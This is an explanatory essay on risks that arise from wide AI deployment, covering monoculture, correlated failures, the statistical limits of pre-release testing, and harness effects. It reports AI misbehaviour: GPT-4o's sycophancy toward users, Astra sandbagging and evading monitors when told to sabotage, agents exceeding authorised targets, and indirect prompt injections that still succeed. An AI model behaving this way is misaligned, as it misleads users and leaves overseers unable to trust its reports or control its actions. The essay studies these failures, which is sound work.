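# Diffusion effects: risks that arise from the wide deployment of AI and that no single developer tests for

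## What are the diffusion effects of AI?

Diffusion effects are the effects of many people and organisations using AI at once, and of their AI systems acting on one another. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defined them as "the aggregate effects of widespread deployment of and interactions between AI models and systems". A bank whose chatbot gives one customer bad advice has an ordinary fault to fix, but fifty banks might rent the same model and all give the same bad advice on the same morning. The harm would then depend on how widely the model had spread, and a test of one chatbot would not show it.

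Here, a model is the trained network before anyone adds tools, instructions or an application. An AI system, such as ChatGPT, is a model together with the software people use to access it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. A deployment is one use of a model by a particular person or organisation for a particular purpose, so a single model can have millions of deployments. Developers mostly study the model itself, through pre-deployment evaluations, which test what it can do and what it tends to do before it is released.

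### How widely people and firms use AI

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, and that more than 100 million people paid for it (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). The weekly count had passed one billion only in August (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

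Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the results released on 22 October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes, as did 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in the year and found that 69% of firms used AI. Some of the gap probably comes from the two-week window and from which firms each survey reached. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

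Agents are less common than chatbots. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Of those users, 86% relied on standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while apparently only 18% had adopted agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). Alumni of a business course are hardly typical of small firms, so the shares among small firms generally may well be lower.

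The number of agents could rise quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that stay on all the time, act without a prompt, and each have their own cloud computer for browsing the web. In December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Mediasat reported that dots are on by default in the workspaces of OpenAI's enterprise customers. They can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Far fewer people may use dots than have access to them, but a default setting lets one company put the same agent into many organisations at once.

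### Model-level governance and the gains it misses

Most rules for advanced AI apply to the model itself. Goemans and colleagues use "model-level governance" for measures that depend on what tests find a model able to do. If an evaluation suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can train it to refuse, restrict access to it, or better protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

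This approach assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. That was a fair assumption for large language models for years, because their performance rose predictably with the scale of training. Only a handful of companies could pay for the largest training runs, so regulators could reasonably focus on those companies in the months before a release.

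Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which the approach weakens. Developers may miss capabilities in testing that users later draw out of the model, which the paper calls elicitation failure. They may find a danger and be unable to remove it. Or the harm from overlooking a capability may grow. The paper concentrates on elicitation and on "non-model gains", which are increases in capability that do not come from training a better base model, and three of which already matter.

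Inference gain is the improvement in a model's performance from using more computing power while it answers, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has little control over how people use it. Safeguards on the strongest proprietary models therefore offer less protection when a weaker open-weight model can catch up by using more computing power.

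Systems gain comes from the tools, elaborate prompts, and scaffolds that people build around a model. A scaffold is software that gives a model memory and a way to split up work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. A scaffold often costs little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is public.

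Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's store of undisclosed software flaws, so people without access to them cannot easily estimate its size. But the problem is limited to the few actors who hold such assets.

The paper then looks ahead to three further limits: embodiment, continual learning and diffusion. Embodiment puts a model in control of a robot, so a false statement can cause a physical accident. Continual learning would let a model's weights keep changing after release, so the model in use would drift away from the one the developer tested. Present models are largely static, partly because new learning tends to damage old skills.

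Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, since the most impressive scaffolds have run on frontier or near-frontier models. They reply that as weaker systems improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the maximum capability stays the same. The objection is strong against concerns about inference and systems gains, but much weaker against concerns about diffusion, because a flawed model can still do damage if everyone relies on it, even when its abilities are modest and fully understood.

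### A definition in two paragraphs

Goemans and colleagues write that diffusion can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict at the level of the model. They give two examples of the risks. The first is monoculture, in which people rely on one or a few models, so a subtle flaw in a model appears wherever it is used. The second is cascading failures, which may follow when agents become common in interdependent systems such as financial markets and one failure sets off others. They add that the severity will depend on regulation in each sector and on society's resilience, and they suggest governing organisations and agents as well as models.

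The paper includes little else about diffusion. It has no experiment on diffusion and no estimate of its size, and it states that even "nowcasting", working out where things stand today, is difficult.

Only some diffusion effects belong in a list of capability gains, which is also a problem with listing diffusion there. Collective capability belongs because a group of agents may be able to do something that no member can. Monoculture is a different kind of effect, since fifty banks with the same faulty chatbot gain no new capability but fail together. The definition is more useful than the heading it appears under because it refers to aggregate effects, which include both cases.

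### Structural risk

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, had helped make a broader version of the argument seven years earlier. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

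One proposed illustration is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped start and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the trains contributed to the war even though they ran as intended.

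Zwetsloot and Dafoe also proposed a rough test for structural causes. The cause is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same even if one person had been less malicious or one engineer more careful. They compared such dangers to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, warned that defining structural risk by the importance of structural causes leaves its boundaries vague, and that some structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 shows why. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, although the crash looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a jerky ride would look bad beside competitors'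 cars.

Diffusion effects are a narrower category than structural risks because they require many deployments. An AI system that let one state track another's missile submarines could raise the risk of nuclear war. That would be a structural risk even if only one copy of the system existed.

### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

Economists had long studied a related problem called systemic risk, the risk that a whole system, such as a banking system, breaks down rather than just one firm within it. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguished two sources of such breakdowns. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, like an earthquake. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies, and they argued that it does the greatest damage in finance.

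Danielsson and Shin explained this with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000 to a crowd of thousands. Within moments it was swaying so violently that some people clung to the rails, and it was closed for more than 18 months. The crowd's weight was well within what the bridge was designed to carry. But each walker also pushes sideways with every step, with a force of about 25 newtons, a tenth of the downward force. The engineers had presumably expected these sideways pushes to cancel out across thousands of unrelated steps. Danielsson and Shin pointed out that once the deck moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same time to keep their balance. The adjustments pushed the deck further, which called for larger adjustments.

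On this account, endogenous risk arises when individuals react to their environment and their actions also change it. Danielsson and Shin compared the usual practice of risk management to roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel, but a market in which traders respond to one another is closer to poker.

They were wrong that walkers falling into step drove the London Millennium Bridge's sway. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) reviewed observations from almost 30 bridges and found little evidence of matched footsteps. They argued that uncoordinated walkers were enough to cause the sway, and that where people did fall into step, the swaying had caused it.

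The mechanism goes like this. Imagine two people who put a foot down at the same moment, leaning in opposite directions, so that their sideways forces cancel. The deck then shifts a little to the left. One person's leg now slants more and pushes harder to the side; the other's slants less and pushes more weakly. What remains is a small net push in the direction in which the deck was already moving. Engineers call this negative damping, since ordinary damping takes energy out of a vibration and this puts energy in. Belykh and colleagues write the total damping as

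c_T = c_0 + Nσ

where c_0 is the bridge's natural damping, N is the number of walkers and σ is the average contribution of each, which is usually negative. Once N exceeds −c_0/σ, the total falls below zero and any slight sway grows exponentially. When the engineers tested the closed bridge they found the threshold at 156 people, as Danielsson and Shin report. Up to that number the movement increased only slightly with each arrival. Ten more people made it increase sharply.

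If anything, the correction makes the example more worrying for AI, because it means that people's reasonable reactions can add up to a dangerous one even if the people are different and do not coordinate. The threshold also matters, since a trial with a hundred people would have passed.

σ describes a single walker, and researchers can study it in a laboratory if the walker is on a moving surface. Similarly, some collective effects of AI might show up in tests of a single agent if testers first reproduced the conditions that a crowd of agents would create.

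### Four routes from wide deployment to harm

Diffusion effects arise most simply when a rare behaviour is multiplied by scale, even if the deployments are unrelated. Suppose an assistant does something harmful to one user in a million each week. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 1,200 cases a week and more than 60,000 a year, some of which will happen in unusually bad circumstances.

When many firms use the same AI model, their failures can happen at the same time, even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a thousand firms each use an AI system that makes a serious error on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, about ten firms have an error on a typical day, and the other 990 can cover for them. If all the firms use one model and the errors have a common cause, then in the extreme case all thousand have an error on the same one day in a hundred, and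 none do on the other 99. An auditor who looked at only one firm would see the same record in both cases.

Risks can arise from interaction between agents, as the bridge illustrates. Agents that trade, negotiate or answer each other's messages meet both of Danielsson and Shin's conditions, so a small disturbance can grow as it passes among them. Groups of agents may also achieve things, wanted or unwanted, that no member could achieve alone. Shared models can make these risks worse, because copies of one model are likely to react to the same event in the same way.

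Harms that accumulate slowly have no moment of failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, distinguishes sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout that begins with a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion on a large scale. Its example of erosion is social media, where it describes ranking algorithms and public opinion as reinforcing each other and increasing polarisation. How much of that the algorithms cause is still disputed after many years and a great deal of data, which suggests that a gradual effect of AI would be hard to establish while it was under way.

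## Why do developers' tests miss what happens after release?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on prompts the developer has written or collected. The developer then has to judge from the results how the model will behave in billions of conversations with strangers, many of whom will use it through other companies' software. Developers report these tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

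### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's capabilities with the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore isolated the model more strictly and encrypted saved copies of it. The company also introduced an alignment test that could block even internal use.

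Measuring a capability requires elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who give a model poor tools or too little time will underrate it. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave. OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts that would get past the training of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. In a harder test, attackers read Astra's replies and changed their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts.

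OpenAI also tested indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but about one in 480 still worked. At that rate, about 2,100 of every million similar attacks would succeed.

To test for more ordinary safety problems, OpenAI used difficult, realistic conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

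Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. It bases much of its conclusion on the finding that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". Such comparisons save work, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over. Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating to "low" in a later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

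Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limits. OpenAI now states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The number of tests is part of the reason.

### What zero failures in 10,000 tests can establish

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and that each test is an independent random draw from those conversations. The probability that n tests all come out clean is

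(1 − p)^n

After a clean run, a tester can ask how high p could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the result is consistent with up to 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number could be far lower, even zero. But a model that failed once in every million conversations would have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about a thousand times in a billion conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, a developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

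The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and developers' safety tests generally don't. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Finding no failures in hard cases is therefore more reassuring than 3/n suggests. But if people start using the model in a way that no tester considered, the bound does not apply to those conversations, because the sample included none like them.

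### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A developer can't run three billion tests, but it can learn more from each one. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, so a query the model would always refuse looks the same as one that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question.

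The method, which came mostly from researchers at Anthropic, looks at how this probability grows among the most dangerous queries. In a sample of 1,000, the top query gives a rough idea of the worst one in a thousand, and the tenth gives an idea of the worst one in a hundred. A deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include some that are worse than anything in the sample. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score

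ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line:

Q(n) ≈ α + β log n

Here Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and α and β are constants. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the small sample, then extended it to larger values of n.

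To check their forecasts against known results, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

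When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

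Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. This probability can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63%.

In a second experiment, the model received one of 100,000 sets of instructions that gave it a personality and a job, such as health assistant. It then answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a developer mainly needs a forecast when nothing in the sample has yet gone wrong, and in those cases the average error was 0.14. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does with real tools.

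For most of the misuse results, the researchers took another shortcut. They measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than generating and checking thousands of answers but leaves out the many other ways to word a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its answers.

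The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue, but checking it at that scale would cost too much. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments can't show what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt. Finally, the tester has to know which behaviour to look for.

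### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update reached everyone on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

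OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update that made its model too agreeable. The offline evaluations, which run the model on stored prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users, so they had little bearing on whether the model was too agreeable to ordinary ones.

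Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

More A/B tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A test with ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Users' liking for flattery may also have caused part of the problem during training, when OpenAI added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

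By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also learned that many users had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery about a school essay is mostly harmless, but it could be dangerous for someone in a manic episode who wants encouragement to spend their savings. So a model can become riskier without changing, because people begin to trust it with different things.

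This episode shows that an important test was missing. A sycophancy test of the model on its own might well have caught the fault. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

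Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal intent.

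These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who experience them. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell and have nobody else to talk to. To estimate the model's effect, researchers would need a comparison, perhaps between users and similar people who don't use chatbots, or between groups of users who received different versions of the model.

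The counts are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. The test would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false positives to find more real cases.

The estimates are more useful for designing tests. About 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. OpenAI therefore built a separate test from more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The version of GPT-5 released in August met the company's standards in 27% of them, and the updated version met them in 92%. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the 27% figure is weak evidence of how the model handled the average conversation with a distressed person. The company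 added these mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October, when hundreds of millions of people were already using the product.

### What others build around a model

The software around a model can change its abilities so much that testing the model alone is misleading. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions, provides a clear measurement of this. A model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves.

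On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. With this harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote between moves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

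The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize also published the results for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, scores with the adapter and the standard harness differed by 36 to more than 80 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

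OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. They discovered that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

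Such results are easy to misread. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses, and TNW admitted that its own coverage had made this comparison. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The change of model therefore accounted for 54.9 percentage points of the gap, and the change in harness software added the other 37.2.

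The comparison shows that testing a model with a plain harness can badly underestimate its abilities. It concerns puzzle games, though, and the effect on dangerous abilities could be larger or smaller. The adapter also relies on OpenAI's own features, so outsiders did not find an ability that the developer had missed. Still, a safety tester who used a plain harness could make the same mistake, and outsiders have strong reasons to look for a better one. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the autumn of 2025. Non-model gains like this can continue as long as people have access to the model.

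### How far staged release, monitoring and better elicitation help

Developers can reply that testing continues after release. They can release to a few users first, watch what happens, and improve their tests as they learn. All of this helps, but more with some kinds of failure than others.

A staged release increases the sample. If the first stage includes a million conversations and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, which is a hundredth of the bound from 10,000 tests. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. For advanced cybersecurity work, it planned to start with a group of testers and then widen access for defensive use.

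A staged release can catch a problem only if the early users resemble the later ones and the developer recognises the failure when it occurs. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and its results encouraged OpenAI to go ahead. A stage that lasts a few days also can't reveal a problem that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

Monitoring can catch what earlier stages missed. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o about five days after it began rolling out the new one. That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, but long enough for a great many people to receive bad advice. After its work on distress, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards, as measured by its own definitions, had become 65% to 80% less common in the areas it studied. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations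 found a smaller drop in undesirable answers, 39% to 52%, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes considerable computing power. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which has become less informative. Astra includes incriminating details in it less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in some tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage, it evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall, so it seems to need monitoring less. Developers have much less opportunity to monitor open-weight models.

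Better elicitation deals most directly with the harness problem. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources and time could get out of a model, instead of trying to find its limit. They also want developers to retest released models when someone discovers a new technique. They concede that developers might still fail to anticipate everything others can do.

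Developers can also turn incidents into tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This looks like progress, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials, since even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. OpenAI also built this test only after the attack had revealed the behaviour to test for.

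Even a very good monitor that reviews each conversation separately may miss errors that are dangerous only when many deployments make them at once.

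## What happens when many deployments rely on the same few models?

When many firms use the same model, their errors can happen at the same time without becoming more frequent. A basic statistical formula shows how much worse the worst days become.

### Correlation and the worst days

Take again the thousand firms whose AI systems each make a serious error on one day in a hundred. Let n be the number of firms, p the probability that a firm has an error on a given day, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two firms. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0, and if the firms always fail together, it is 1. On average, a share p of the firms fails each day, whatever the value of ρ. The variance of that share, which measures how far it tends to swing from its average, is

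p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

This result follows from the variance of the number of failing firms. Each of the n firms adds p(1 − p) to that variance. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of firms adds ρp(1 − p), because a failure at one makes a failure at the other more likely. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of firms that fail.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret. For the thousand firms, it is about 0.3 percentage points when ρ is 0, so on almost every day fewer than 2% of them fail. When ρ is 0.3, it is about 5.5 percentage points, although the average is still 1%.

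Adding firms pushes the standard deviation toward zero only if their errors are independent. With 10,000 firms, it falls to 0.1 points when ρ is 0 but stays at about 5.5 when ρ is 0.3, because a larger n shrinks only the 1/n term. Even a ρ of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation for a thousand firms, to about 1 point.

The formula doesn't determine how many firms fail on a bad day, which depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose that on 30% of days all thousand firms face the same situation and either all succeed or all fail, and that on the other days they fail independently. Then ρ is 0.3, and all the firms fail together about once a year. If their errors were always independent, thirty or more firms would fail on the same day less than once in ten thousand years.

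### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in ordinary conditions. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of plants that share a weakness, so it suggests that the danger arises mainly in unusual conditions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own human reviewer rank the candidates or buys an algorithmic ranking, which is the same for every customer. The firms then choose in a random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

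To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a pool has one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. A firm's own reviewer ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use their own reviewers, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm has a 70% chance of hiring her. Its reviewer ranks her first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 60% plus 70% of the remaining 40%, or 88%.

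If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so both miss the candidate whenever she is ranked last. Each firm now has a better ranking, but the chance that either hires her falls to 85% because the second firm no longer evaluates her independently.

Neither firm has a reason to go back, as one firm's chance of hiring her shows:

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
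|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect. One condition is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first candidate is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second benefits when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

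The losses they calculated were small. With three candidates and one common kind of random error, the hires were worth about 4% less than with human reviewers. In a case with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The authors point out that such losses would be hard to notice, but losses this small are also a weak reason to give up a useful tool. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. A good enough algorithm also removes the problem. In the example above, the firms do better by sharing the algorithm if it ranks the outstanding candidate first more than 76% of the time.

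### People whom every system rejects

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the quality of the people whom firms hire. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned with applicants whom every firm turns away. They called this "outcome homogenization" and measured it by dividing the observed rate of such failures by the rate to expect if the failures were independent:

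H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same applicant in one case out of a thousand. If all three wrongly reject the same 2% of applicants, H is 20. If they use one identical system, all three wrongly reject the same 10%, and H is 100.

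Dividing by the expected rate separates homogenisation from accuracy, so H can be high even when every system makes few mistakes. But a value above 1 doesn't prove that a shared algorithm is the cause. Human managers with the same prejudices also reject the same people, and some applicants are unqualified for every job they seek. H is most useful for comparing sets of systems that differ in how much they share.

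Bommasani and colleagues made such comparisons with German credit records and US census data. They trained systems for different tasks, such as predicting income and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing the records generally raised H but left error rates almost unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Homogenisation was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every system fails.

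Sharing a model had less consistent effects. One experiment used CLIP, a general image model, to build systems that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To the researchers' surprise, these systems were less homogeneous than systems trained from scratch. The researchers suspected that the systems trained only on the celebrity photographs had all learned the quirks of that collection, and that CLIP's much broader training data had protected against this.

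H was also higher when developers left CLIP's network unchanged and added a simple classifier than when they retrained all of it. A firm that rents a chatbot model and only writes instructions for it also leaves the network unchanged, though the experiment didn't include that case.

### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one widely used model from several models failing together, as when different trading programs all sell at once. Choosing different suppliers protects competing firms against the first risk, but it protects them against the second only if the models make different errors.

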